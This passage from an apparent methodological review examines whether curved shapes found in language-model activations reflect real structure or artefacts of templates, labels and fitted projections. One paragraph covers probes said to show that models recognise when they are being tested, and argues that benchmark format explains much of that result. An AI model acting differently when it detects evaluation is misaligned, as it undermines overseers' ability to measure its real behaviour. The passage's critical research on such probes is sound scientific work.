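Proponents of curved representations can accept nearly all of this. Language models learn by predicting text, so their activations naturally reflect its statistics, but later layers can use a regular arrangement whatever produced it. Karkada and colleagues agree that representations ultimately matter because the model exploits their geometry, and they cite the line-breaking study of Claude 3.5 Haiku as an example. That study's findings are also hard to explain by word statistics alone, because a character count isn't a word that occurs near other words.

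Prieto and colleagues give two cases in which the data contain no correlations that could produce the shape. One small network learned to add numbers in a cycle, and another learned to give the direction from one US city to another. Each pair appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities appeared together more often than any others. The first network still developed circles, and the second developed a map. They then took the dimensions outside the circles or map, over 90% of the total, and replaced the activity there with its average. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 94% for the sums and from 98% to 93% for the cities. Removing the circles or map instead cut accuracy to 3% for the sums and 22% for the cities, which is no better than guessing among four directions.

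They call such features value-coding, because the network stores a quantity it needs, and contrast them with presence-coding features, which only mark that a word is there and form a shape when the words are correlated. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether the shape follows the correlations in the data. If it doesn't, the task probably produced it. But a shape that does follow them could be of either kind. Months are correlated in text, and a language model may also have to calculate with them, so a month circle that matches Wikipedia's statistics could be a by-product of those correlations, a structure the model needs for calculation, or a by-product that some later layer has learned to use.

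## Does the shape survive a change of prompt?

Researchers usually write the model's input sentences themselves, and an activation at or after the word "Monday" reflects the surrounding words as well as the day. A shape in the plot may therefore come from the weekdays, the sentences, or a particular combination of the two.

### What the template adds

The simplest account treats an activation as a sum:

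activation = template part + concept part + noise

Take two templates and one yes-or-no concept, such as whether a statement is true. Let s be 1 for the first template and −1 for the second, and let y be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Then, apart from a constant,

x = a · s · u + c · y · v + noise

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, and a and c are the strengths of the template and the concept. If both labels occur equally often in both templates, the template adds a² to the variance along u and the concept adds c² to the variance along v. If a is larger than c, the first component therefore separates the templates. Colouring the dots by label would reveal this, because each cluster would contain both colours.

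The colours mislead when template and label go together. Suppose that a is 3, the noise has a variance of 1, and c is 0, so the model's activations contain no concept signal at all. Suppose also that template and label have a correlation of 0.8, which means that 90% of the true statements use the first template and 90% of the false ones use the second. On the template axis, the class mean for true statements is

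0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · (−3) = 2.4

and the class mean for false statements is −2.4. The means lie 4.8 apart, and the plot shows two clear clusters, each about nine-tenths one colour.

Subtracting each template's mean from its activations exposes the problem. In this example, both class means then drop to zero. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose it, because shuffled labels no longer follow the template and separate much worse than the real ones. Plotting held-out sentences wouldn't help either, since they have the same correlation between label and template.

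If the concept has an effect, this correction also removes part of it, because the mean of a template that contains mostly true statements is shifted towards true. If the correlation between template and concept is r, the distance between the class means along v shrinks from 2c to 2c(1 − r²). When r is 0.8, 36% of the distance is left. When r is 1, none is left, and no calculation can separate the effect of the template from that of the concept.

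Some published evidence comes close to that extreme. Several studies trained linear probes to tell test questions from ordinary requests, and took their success as a sign that models recognise when someone is testing them. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that the test questions came in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, and the ordinary requests did not. A probe trained this way on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once another model had rewritten them in a benchmark format. When the training data included both formats under both labels, this error rate fell to 7.2%. But the second probe may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than testing, because the informal "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset.

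### Banana and shed

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) examined methods that look for a model's knowledge in its activations without using labels, and showed how easily wording can determine what PCA finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, two versions of each film review, one ending with the verdict "positive" and the other with "negative". After removing the average effect of each ending, they subtracted one version's activation from the other's and ran PCA on the differences. The first component separated favourable from unfavourable reviews fairly well.

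They then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The first component now separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts and classified the reviews no better than chance.

This result also shows a limit of the additive model. Both versions of a review ended with the same random word, so the subtraction would have removed a purely additive effect. The word must have changed how "positive" and "negative" affected the activation. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, base their remedy on this explanation. They average the activations for the two versions of each review, sort the averages into clusters, and normalise within each cluster, separately for the "positive" and "negative" versions. In Mistral 7B, the first component's accuracy on the reviews rose from 0.51 to 0.81, compared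 with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. Centring within groups can therefore help even when the researcher doesn't know the groups in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction, the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. The first component then tracked her opinion instead of the review. They note that the component may only reflect whether her opinion matches the final verdict. The effect varies between models. Laurito and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, the first component still classified 68% of the reviews correctly.

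The prompt's wording affected accuracy even without a distraction. On statements that play on common misconceptions, the first component's accuracy in Mistral 7B was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with an instruction to take each claim literally and avoid myths. Normalising within clusters can remove a competing feature, but it changed neither figure, so the instruction seems to have changed how the model represents the answer.

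### True and false cities

Templates can also make a real difference visible. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, ran PCA on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it judged statements as true or false. For statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", the true and false ones begin to split at layer 8. By layer 14 a straight line almost separates them, and they stay apart up to layer 32. They show no such split on CommonClaim and CounterFact, two collections of varied claims.

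True and false statements about cities use the same sentence, so the template didn't create this split in the way the worked example describes. Instead, it removed other differences between statements. When only the city and the country vary, truth can be one of the largest differences left. In free text, vocabulary and sentence structure vary much more and can dominate the first components. In line with this, Long and colleagues found that probes trained on templated statements still had some success on both open-domain collections, so the missing split is weak evidence that the information is missing.

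It is less clear that the split represents truth. The activations come from the token just before the model's answer, so the two clusters may reflect whether the model is about to say "True" or "False". The model answered about 97% of the simple templated statements correctly, so truth and answer nearly coincide. Telling it to lie doesn't separate truth from answer well either, because it then answered correctly only about 10% of the time. A plot of its answers would still show two clusters, with the colours swapped. On the open-domain claims it was right about 75% of the time, which may also have blurred the plot.

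The choice of layer matters as well. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on similar city statements in the same model. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. They had probably picked up whether the city and country belong together, which indicates truth only in sentences without "not". An early-layer plot of the affirmative statements alone would have looked like a clean separation by truth. The probes worked on both kinds of sentence only from the middle layers on.

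### Abstract and concrete words

In Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, a difference between abstract and concrete words survived a change of template. An initial experiment found that ten abstract words, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone", activated largely different features of a sparse autoencoder. But the concrete words appeared in prompts like "One of the components of limestone is", while the abstract words appeared in a different template about the nuances of a debate, so template and label were perfectly correlated.

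A follow-up put all twenty words into four shared frames, then tried the words alone and in Wikipedia sentences. The overlap is the number of features active for both groups divided by the number active for either.

| Input | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Separate template for each group | 0.059 |
| Shared frames, such as "Tell me about limestone" | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The word alone | 0.154 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

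The overlap was three to four times as large in the shared frames, so the original templates had exaggerated the separation. The groups still differed, even when the words appeared without a sentence. In the initial experiment, weaker contrasts such as positive versus negative words had given overlaps of 0.28 to 0.29. The Wikipedia overlap was higher, but the figures are hard to compare because varied sentences activate more features in both groups and the follow-up measured at a different token. Random splits of the same twenty words would have been a better baseline, because any two groups of ten words will differ in some features.

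The features behind the separation were less stable than the separation itself. How strongly a feature favoured one group in full sentences was only weakly correlated (0.21) with how strongly it did so for the bare words. Fifty-seven features favoured concrete words in at least four of the five frames, and 18 favoured abstract words that often. Similarly, the weekdays could form a ring under two different prompts, but in a different plane for each.

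### A different question, a different arrangement

Proponents of curved representations can reply that a shape may depend on the prompt and still be real. Arranging photos by the number of people in them is useful when a model is prompted to count those people, but not when it is prompted to name the artistic style.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) found such rearrangements in three language models and three models that also process images. For example, they gave one model 1,000 photos with the question "Are there people?" and then with "How many people?". Under the second question, the distance between two photos' activations in the late layers increased with the difference in the number of people shown.

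They then looked for a single map that would turn the activations under one question into those under another, and tested it on held-out inputs. Moving every activation by the same vector explained the largest share of the change. This shift is the template part of the additive model, and it doesn't change the distances between activations. To come close to the new arrangement, they needed an affine map, which can also stretch and shear the activations. An affine map can turn a ring into an ellipse or flatten it, but it can't bend a straight line into an arc. If the same holds for concepts such as weekdays, the question affects which shapes stand out in a PCA plot more than whether they are curved.

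Inserting the mapped activations at one layer also moved the model's answers towards those it gives to the other question, and an affine map brought them closer than a shift alone. The fitted maps mostly still worked when the researchers reworded the target question. But the activations came from the last token of the prompt, where the late layers compute the answer, so an arrangement by number may partly reflect the number word that comes next.

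Single words don't all move the same way when the template changes. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral template and into five others that asked about things such as a word's category or the feelings it evokes. They conclude that no single direction dominates the movement, partly because the first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in movement. This is weak evidence against the additive model, because PCA normally subtracts the average movement first.

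The angle measurements are more informative. Words typically moved at 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, while unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. At those angles, roughly 40% to 60% of a typical movement's squared length lies along the average direction, so the additive model captures around half of a template's effect on a word. The rest depends partly on meaning. Abstract words moved at wider angles to the average direction, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, though these correlations were modest (0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value). A template can therefore distort an arrangement of concepts as well as shift it, even if natural context mostly shifts all seven weekdays together.

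A real rearrangement for the task should change with the question but survive a paraphrase, so one can tell it from an artefact by changing the question and the wording separately. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues fit this pattern. For simple facts, asking in the prompt whether the statement was correct made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions, and replacing the final colon with a full stop didn't change the result in the layers where the probes worked. The same test would be useful for the task-dependent shapes found with supervised scaling, which fits the projection to labels.

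### Crossed and held-out templates

Many published shapes were found using a single prompt template, such as "The date is …" for years. In the additive model, a constant contribution from the template can't produce a shape, because PCA removes it by subtracting the mean. But testing one template isn't enough to establish whether the shape would appear with a different one.

For that, every label has to occur equally often in every template. With seven weekdays and ten templates, this gives 70 combinations. Write x̄(t, d) for the average activation for template t and day d, x̄(t) and x̄(d) for the averages over one template and one day, and x̄ for the overall average. The concept part for a day is x̄(d) − x̄, and what the additive model leaves unexplained is

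x̄(t, d) − x̄(t) − x̄(d) + x̄

If these remainders are short compared with the concept parts, the days have nearly the same arrangement in all ten templates. The class means alone can't show this, because a single template with a very wide ring can produce a ring in the average of all ten.

The next step is to centre the activations within each template, fit PCA to eight of the templates, and plot the two held-out templates on the same components. If the ring reappears in the right order, it occupies the same plane in the new sentences. If it doesn't, it may have moved to another plane, as the grid of words did when Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples. Such a move wouldn't change the distances between the days in the full space, so comparing those distances between templates can show whether the shape stayed the same. If they differ too, the shape depends on the template.

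Similarity across templates also needs a baseline. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, compares PCA directions for the same concept under different templates with those for different concepts under the same template. The directions for the same concept were much more similar.

Simple word counts are another baseline. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, wrote 653 messages about emotional difficulties in six framings each, such as a clinical note or a request for guidance. PCA plots of the activations partly separated the framings. The researchers then trained probes on five framings to predict whether a model had read too much into a message, and tested them on the sixth.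 Balanced accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, so the probes worked to some extent on a framing they hadn't been trained on. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored 0.89 to 0.94, but apparently on framings it had already seen. Without its score on the held-out framing, we can't tell how much of the probes' success came from vocabulary.

Templates written by one researcher tend to resemble each other, so natural text is a harder test. But natural text also brings back the original problem, because seasonal words near the month names could arrange the months' average activations in a ring. It is safer to fit the components to crossed templates and use natural sentences only for plotting.

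Whether a prompt appears to change the geometry can also depend on which token positions are measured. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) told language models to sort sentences by emotion. This instruction hardly changed how separable the emotions were in activations averaged over the sentence's tokens, but it made them clearly more separable at the last token of the prompt from about layer 8 onwards. Worked examples increased separability in both places.

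*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeats PCA for each combination of layer and token position. At key positions, the first component accounts for 44% to 71% of the variance. The paper still calls its curved shapes descriptive, because they rest on two-dimensional views of a 2,560-dimensional space.

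## How much of the shape comes from the labels?

PCA computes directions from a table of numbers without using the labels, and it returns directions whether the rows come from sentences about Monday or from noise. But the researcher uses the labels both before and after the PCA step, and some other methods fit the projection itself to the labels.

### Before and after the projection

Averaging activations by class can reveal a shape that is hidden in a plot of individual activations. Suppose the class means for the seven days of the week lie on a ring of radius one, and individual activations scatter around their means with a standard deviation of 3 along each axis of the plot. The ring then accounts for about 5% of the variance in its own plane, and a plot of individual activations shows a round cloud. Averages over 400 sentences per day have a standard deviation of only 3/√400 = 0.15, so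 a plot of them shows a clean ring. Both plots are correct, but a reader who sees only the averages can't tell how widely the individual activations scatter. The model's later layers also receive individual activations rather than averages.

A line drawn through the days from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday forms a closed loop wherever the dots lie, and a smooth curve fitted through the class means makes the loop look more convincing. A colour scale that follows the label turns any trend in the plot into a gradient, which is easy to mistake for a path.

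The researcher also chooses the layer, the token and the components, often by looking for where the pattern is clearest. The chosen plot is less surprising if the researcher passed over many others.

### Any picture from 49 prompts

Labels influence the shape most when a researcher fits the projection to them. With few enough points, such a fit succeeds on any data.

Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ with d coordinates each, where n is at most d + 1. Assume that they are in general position, which here means that the differences x₁ − xₙ, …, xₙ₋₁ − xₙ are linearly independent. Now choose any n places t₁, …, tₙ on the page. A linear map can send independent vectors anywhere, so there is a matrix W with

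W (xᵢ − xₙ) = tᵢ − tₙ for every i from 1 to n − 1

and it doesn't matter what W does to the remaining directions. The projection

x ↦ W (x − xₙ) + tₙ

then puts every activation exactly on its chosen place. Apart from a shift of the whole picture, it is linear.

Activations in Mistral 7B have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear projection with an intercept can be fitted to place up to 4,097 of them at any chosen positions. It could arrange the activations from the 49 weekday questions of Engels and colleagues in a perfect circle or the letter R. Shuffling the labels or replacing the activations with random numbers would still allow an exact fit.

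The fit gets worse only gradually as the number of prompts grows. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, an unrestricted linear fit with d coordinates and n prompts still explains on average d/(n − 1) of the variance of the target picture. With 4,096 coordinates, that is half the variance for 8,193 prompts and 8% for 50,000.

Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting their circle, so they could not have fitted 49 arbitrary positions perfectly. But the 49 prompts have only seven targets, one per day. If every activation equaled the mean for its day, five components would reproduce, on average, five sixths of the variance of any arrangement of the seven days. A good fit to the circle would therefore be weak evidence, and the case for these circles depends on the interventions.

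Searching without labels has a related problem. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) studies the search for interesting-looking projections of M points in N dimensions. If M grows much faster than N, every projection of pure noise to a few dimensions looks like a bell curve, so no projection stands out. Otherwise, noise may contain a direction along which the points closely follow some chosen distribution, although finding that direction can be computationally hard. Labels remove this difficulty when there are few points, because one matrix calculation gives W when every point has a target.

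### The shortest tour through seven days

One can test the order of the days without any projection by computing the distances between the class means in the full space, finding the shortest closed tour that visits each mean once, and comparing it with the calendar. With seven points, a computer can list every tour. If the labels have no relation to the positions, every tour is equally likely to be the shortest, so the chance of matching the calendar is one in 360 for weekdays and about one in 20 million for months, the same as in a random plane.

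The researcher has to fix the criterion beforehand. If they would also have accepted a tour with two neighbouring days swapped, there are eight acceptable tours instead of one, and the chance of a random match rises to one in 45.

A match shows that the positions are related to the calendar, but the relation may be cruder than a full cycle. Suppose a model places Saturday and Sunday close together and treats the other days as unrelated. Any short tour then visits the weekend days in succession, and one of the 120 tours that do so is in calendar order, so a match has a 1 in 120 probability by chance. If the months form four tight groups by season, with no order within or between the groups, the probability is 1 in 3,888. Months in calendar order are good evidence of structure finer than seasons, while the weekday result is less secure. The test also can't detect curvature, because a closed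 random walk passes it as easily as a flat ring.

### Rival shapes for dates and times

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) openly fit the projection to the labels and compare how well different shapes fit. They gave language models (2 to 70 billion parameters) short passages about three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label y is the date for the correct answer, scaled from 0 to 1 over the year.

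Each candidate shape is a formula for the distance between two labels. For a circle it is

d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

For a line, the distance is just δ, and for clusters it is 0 within a class and 1 between classes. The double-centring formula from the work on horseshoes turns the table of squared distances into ideal coordinates Y, here in three dimensions. A regression then finds the map from the centred activations X to those coordinates:

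W = YᵀX (XᵀX + 0.1 · I)⁻¹

The small term 0.1 · I keeps the map from becoming too extreme. Finally, the method projects held-out activations and measures how far their distances are from the ideal ones:

S = Σ (‖W xᵢ − W xⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. The held-out data are essential because almost any shape would have fitted the training data. Each search used at most 500 activations, and each activation has between 2,048 and 3,072 coordinates in the three main models.

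These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta:

| Label | Best shape | Score | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Season | clusters | 5.51 | 1.00 |
| Duration | line, logarithmic scale | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| How often something happens | line, logarithmic scale | 3.41 | 0.52 |
| Date of a historical event | semicircle | 1.97 | 0.72 |
| Time of day | circle | 1.21 | 0.99 |
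| Part of the day | clusters | 5.67 | 0.96 |

The activations clearly contain information about most of these labels, but for time of day the score is only a little better than with shuffled labels. In Qwen2.5 3B, the two scores are even closer, at 1.04 against 0.98.

Comparing one shape with another is harder because the scores have different starting points. Suppose the held-out dots form a bell-shaped cloud that has nothing to do with the labels. If r is the distance between two dots and the cloud has the most favourable size, then

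S = 1 − mean(r)² · mean(d)² / ( mean(r²) · mean(d²) )

For a round cloud in a plane and a circular target, this equals 1 − 2/π, which gives a score of 1.01. For dots scattered along a line and a linear target, it equals 1 − 4/(3π), which gives a score of 0.55. The shuffled scores in the table are close to these values. A circle therefore scores about 0.46 higher than a line even without any information about the label.

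For the time of day in Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 1.21 and the line 0.72, a lead hardly larger than that head start. For dates, in a separate analysis with 500 resamplings of the data, the circle scored 2.27, a semicircle 2.15 and a line 1.85. The dates are certainly in order, but this ranking doesn't establish whether they form a closed ring. Tiblias and colleagues used the resampling to show that the circle's lead was statistically reliable, but a reliable lead can still come from the scoring formula. Checking whether late December lies next to early January would be a more direct test.

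The four clusters for seasons may reflect only the four season words in the prompts. The cue for this task is "The only person born in spring is", so the season of the correct answer appears just before the token where the researchers took the activation. The paper instead presents the clusters as a case of models reshaping a ring of dates to suit a different question. The same goes for the parts of the day, where the cue ends in phrases such as "in the morning is". In another task, the model had to name a person who did something in a warm or cold month. With two labels there is only one distance to match, and six of the seven candidate shapes received exactly the same score.

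The logarithmic lines may also partly reflect the inputs, because Tiblias and colleagues point out that their labels for these quantities were spaced logarithmically. For dates, the cue doesn't contain the answer, but in the paper's two sample prompts all three dates fall within a month of each other. A ring at the end of such prompts could therefore represent the time of year of the whole passage instead of the first person's date.

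They also tested whether the model uses the fitted directions. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, they added random noise to the activation at the end of each date or time, but only within the fitted subspace. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when the subspace had just two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses information in the fitted directions, but this is weak evidence for a particular shape. A random plane in 3,072 dimensions contains on average less than 0.1% of the variance, so noise in almost any plane that distinguishes dates should reduce accuracy more than noise in a random plane, whether the researcher found the plane by fitting a circle or a line.

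### A shape that belongs to another label

A fit to one label can also pick up the shape of a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so an apparent ring of final digits could be an arrangement of these partial products. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for such cases in three language models that were adding and multiplying two-digit numbers. They fitted several named shapes to the activation at the equals sign for each of 108 quantities, such as a carry or the last digit.

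The study compared each shape with a baseline, a cubic curve with no repeating pattern. It then removed the directions for related quantities listed in advance and fitted the shapes again. It calls a shape "owned" if its advantage over the baseline grows after the removal, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, 81% were inherited. Only 46 passed all four of the study's tests, which also covered whether the quantity was readable, which shape it had, and whether changing it affected the output.

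The 81% figure probably overstates how many shapes are inherited. Under this rule, a shape counts as inherited even if it keeps nine tenths of its advantage after the removal. The last digit in multiplication was almost certain to count as inherited, because it is a function of one of the quantities to be removed.

The choice of shape also needs some caution. All 338 clear-cut comparisons selected either a torus or a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value. The means for ten digits can vary in nine independent ways. The ribbon fits them with five features and the cubic baseline with three, so even digits in scrambled order would fit the ribbon better on average. With thousands of arithmetic problems, a modest difference in fit becomes overwhelming statistical evidence. Kumar and colleagues also required these 338 cases to pass a permutation test, which should catch some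 chance fits. A flexible curve with scrambled digits would still be a more informative baseline than a cubic.

### The tree of life in a DNA model

In August 2025, Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* described a much more complex shape. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, predicts DNA letter by letter. The labels were evolutionary distances between more than 2,400 species of bacteria, measured along the branches of a published family tree that biologists built from 120 genes.

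Related species have similar DNA, and similar inputs produce similar activations in almost any model. To reduce this effect, the researchers sampled stretches of 4,000 letters at random and independently from each genome, covering about 5% of it, so two related species rarely contributed the same gene. They averaged the activations over the second half of each stretch and then over all the stretches from a species. The labels had already influenced the analysis, because the researchers chose layer 24 as the one where probes best predicted taxonomic groups.

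They measured geodesic distances in the same way as Modell and colleagues, along a network that joined each species to its 27 nearest neighbours by angle, the smallest number that left no group cut off. These distances rose with evolutionary distance, except among the most distant pairs, nearly all of which involved one unusual order of bacteria. Next they fitted a projection z = W(x − b) to ten dimensions, so that

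β · arccos( cos(z₁, z₂) )

matched the evolutionary distance between two species as closely as possible, where β is a scaling factor. A second term in the training objective rewarded keeping information about x. The fitted distances had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, and the ten dimensions held about 70% of the variance.

This fit uses about 2,400 species and 4,096 coordinates, so the proof above applies. A linear map could have put the training species anywhere in ten dimensions, which makes the 0.98 on those species very weak evidence. The held-out results are much better evidence. The fit was about as good for species held out at random as for the training species. When the researchers held out whole clades, or branches of the tree, the correlation was still about 0.9. Each clade contained only about 1% of the species, though, so many held-out species probably had fairly close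 relatives in the training set.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, a replication published in 2026, found the same tendency but much weaker correlations. The correlation was 0.38 along the network, compared with 0.78 for Goodfire, and 0.50 in the fitted subspace. The 0.50 was measured on the species used in the fit. Since a linear map can place 2,458 species freely, a low value there suggests incomplete fitting more than missing structure. Incomplete fitting can't explain the 0.38, because the measurement along the network involves no fitting. The replication took its species from three files of a larger dataset and used five samples per genome, so uneven coverage and noisier averages are plausible causes.

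Critics have offered a simpler explanation for the tree. They argue that similar DNA gets similar vectors, so the similarity between vectors reflects evolutionary distance. If evolution only ever changed single letters, one could estimate how long ago two species split by counting the letters that differ between their raw sequences. Random sampling rules out this letter-by-letter version of the explanation, because the sampled stretches don't line up. But related species also have similar overall DNA composition, such as the share of the letters G and C, and this similarity remains after averaging over random stretches. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters predicted positions in the ten-dimensional subspace with a correlation of about 0.9.

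The critics also find it unremarkable that the tree appears in a small subspace, because random projections roughly preserve distances. With ten random directions, a typical distance is off by about 22%. A projection with that much error can preserve a broad trend, but a correlation of 0.98 requires fitting the projection.

Defenders reply that the finding is a compact, detectable shape, and that its existence is some evidence that the model uses it. The critics accept this but consider the evidence weak, since the same shape would appear in a model that didn't use it. The critics have the stronger argument. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 infers the species from the style of the DNA to predict the next letters. This is plausible, but a correlation with the tree can't confirm it.

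A baseline from the raw input would help settle how much of the tree comes from the model. One could count each of the 340 possible sequences of one to four DNA letters in the same random stretches, fit the same projection to the counts, and hold out the same clades. If this also gave a correlation of 0.9, the counts would contain the tree about as well as Evo 2 does.

### Controls for a fitted shape

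Tiblias and colleagues appear to have shuffled labels across individual sentences. This test detects a projection that merely fits noise, but not one that imposes an order the activations lack. Suppose the activations for each weekday form a tight group, with no order among the seven groups. A linear map can place the groups around a ring in any order, and new sentences about Monday will fall near the old ones, so the ring also appears in held-out sentences. Shuffling labels across sentences breaks up the groups and removes the ring, so the original ring looks like a real finding.

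It is better to shuffle whole classes, for instance by relabeling every Monday as Thursday and every Thursday as Sunday. With seven days, one can repeat the fit for all 360 possible orders around the ring. If many of the scrambled orders fit as well as the real one, the order in the picture came from the labels.

Holding out an entire class tests more than order. Fit the circle to six days, using the smallest map that places them correctly, and see where the seventh lands. Without noise, the outcome depends on how the class means are arranged:

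| Arrangement of the means | Where the held-out day lands |
|---|---|
| Equidistant points | just past the centre, on the wrong side |
| Closed random walk | in the right direction, 62% of the way out to the ring |
| Flat ring | on the ring, in its proper place |

When the labels are the months of the year, a closed random walk puts the held-out point 87% of the way out, so a little noise can hide the difference between the walk and a flat ring.

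An untrained network is a useful baseline alongside the raw input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends tests of this kind. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish because it didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper demonstrates a similar problem with a copy of BERT, an early language model, that has random weights. It averages the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates every principal component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations pass the usual 5% threshold. If someone checks 20 components in each of 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 correlations should pass by chance.

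Correcting for the number of tests removes such results, but it requires knowing how many plots the researcher inspected. Engels and colleagues searched thousands of panels for shapes. Most had nothing to do with weekdays, so the researchers had fewer chances to find the calendar order than that number suggests. But they would presumably have noticed many other orders and shapes, which increases the number of chances.

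Nobody can count those possibilities exactly, so it is safer to choose the layer, components and shape using one half of the prompts and then test that choice once on the other half. Any comparison with shuffled labels also has to repeat the search. If the published ring is the best of 32 layers, it should be compared with the best of 32 layers for each shuffle.

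## Do the places between the points mean anything?

Researchers can draw a smooth ring through the weekday means even if the model doesn't use the points between them. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight, uncertainty about which of the two days applies, or nothing. To find out, researchers need either inputs whose activations should fall there or an experiment that moves the activation there.

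The formal definition of a representation manifold does not settle this question. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), like the theory of Modell and colleagues, requires a one-to-one, continuous map from values to activations. If the values are moments in a weekly cycle, the map produces an unbroken loop. But if the values are just the names of the seven days, any assignment of names to activations is continuous, because no two names are arbitrarily close, and the "manifold" is seven isolated points.

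### Early and late on Monday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the activations in their plots clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day, and projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the activations for the plain weekdays. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

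A shift common to all seven days can't explain this, since it would push days on one side of the ring forward and days on the other side backward. But the test didn't include phrases unrelated to time, so it's unclear how large a shift any two extra words would cause.

The other evidence for a continuous ring comes from steering. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama's layer 28 activation along the fitted curve, its answers changed smoothly from day to day. Bhalla and colleagues interpreted similar smooth changes as a sign that the manifold has a causal effect on behaviour.

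Smooth changes are weak evidence when the intervention is close to the output. Near the output, the scores of the possible answers change roughly in proportion to how far one moves the activation. Suppose that one answer leads another by k at the start of the path and trails it by k at the end. At a fraction t of the way along, the second answer's share of the two answers' combined probability is

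1 / (1 + e^(−k(2t − 1)))

This rises smoothly for any two words, even unrelated ones such as "Monday" and "giraffe". The argument applies less well to the work of Bhalla and colleagues, who steered Llama at layer 19, with 13 of its 32 layers still to follow.

### Steps around the ring

In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim intervened much earlier. They fitted the ring in the same way, with a spline through the seven class means, and confirmed that the shortest closed tour of the means follows the calendar. Their prompts put the seven days into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the activation a at the weekday's token in layer 2 with

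x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the mean for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point at position u on the spline. Then they recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 28 and the model's prediction for the next token.

Moving around the ring at a constant speed changed the output in seven steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change in between. The contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

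The prompts also differed from those in the earlier steering study. A question such as "What day is two days after Monday?" almost forces the model to choose one of seven words, which might produce steps by itself. The model gave weekdays 74% of the probability after such questions, but only 2% after the sentences. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions, steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at the answer token in layer 28 produced a smooth change. So the earlier smooth result depended on where the researchers intervened.

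Steps of this kind are common. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They mixed the two last-token activations A and B after the first layer and measured how far the model's final activation F moved:

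d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

For such pairs in a small Qwen2 model, d stayed nearly flat, jumped somewhere in the middle, and flattened out again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. In networks with random weights, d followed a nearly straight line instead. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

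Llama's steps therefore show that it handles "Monday" and "Tuesday" much as it handles other pairs of different words. Different words don't always produce steps, since near-synonyms such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave an almost even change. But the experiment doesn't include a continuous concept for comparison. If moving from "60 degrees" to "70 degrees" also produced steps at layer 2, the steps might only reflect that text arrives as separate tokens. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

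### Seven spokes

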